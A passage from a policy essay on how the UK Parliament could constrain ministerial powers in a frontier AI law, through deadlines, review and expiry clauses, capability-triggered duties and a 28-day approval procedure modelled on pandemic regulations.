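She had two complaints, and both apply to a frontier law. The first was that a minister with a broad power can do more than Parliament intended. In her example, one person could undo what peers had spent eight years debating. The second was that a minister can leave the power unused, as ministers did in the months after this power became law. Parliament's right to approve regulations is a weak check on a minister who goes too far, since the Commons last voted any down in 1979, and no check on one who makes no regulations. Mondaq has the same worry about the government's amendments to the cyber bill, which it thinks give more power to the executive than to those who scrutinise it.

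Parliament can guard against inaction by requiring ministers to make regulations by a certain date, rather than only permitting them to. The Online Safety Act gave Ofcom 18 months to submit its main draft codes, and Ofcom met that deadline for the codes on illegal content and on children. To keep ministers from having too much power, the Act itself needs to set limits. Parliament could decide which kind of developer the law covers, what the regulator may order, the maximum penalties and the right of appeal, and let ministers adjust only the measurements. For the most important regulations, it could also require ministers to publish a draft and answer a committee's objections before asking for approval.

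A review date is another way to correct an early law. The cyber bill requires the Secretary of State to report on how the legislation is working, according to Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Third sitting)*. But a review has no effect until someone acts on it, which can take years. The government reviewed the 2018 cyber regulations in 2022 and decided that year to extend them to companies that manage other organisations' IT. Four years later, the bill to do so had still not become law.

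An expiry date puts more pressure on ministers. The rushed surveillance Act of 2014 was due to lapse at the end of 2016, and its replacement, the Investigatory Powers Act, received royal assent a month before then. The deadline worked because ministers wanted to keep the powers, so they found parliamentary time for a new law. But a future government might be happy to let duties expire if large companies dislike them.

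Parliament could also write heavier duties now and have them start only when a model reaches a certain level of capability. For instance, it could require developers to get approval before training a successor to any model that could do most of its own development work. The rule would impose no burden until such a model existed, and Parliament would have made the choice itself before companies came to depend on working without approval. The regulator would need access to unreleased models from the start, or it might not learn that one had reached the limit, and whoever ran the tests would in effect decide when the duties began.

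A procedure from the pandemic could keep that decision with Parliament. Ministers made many of the lockdown regulations with immediate effect, but these lapsed unless both Houses approved them within 28 days. Similarly, an AI regulator could publish its finding and the duties could start the same day, but MPs and peers would vote within a month on whether to keep them. Members would have test results and the company's reply when they voted. They would still be under pressure to accept what ministers had already done, as they were during the pandemic, when they approved the regulations almost every time.
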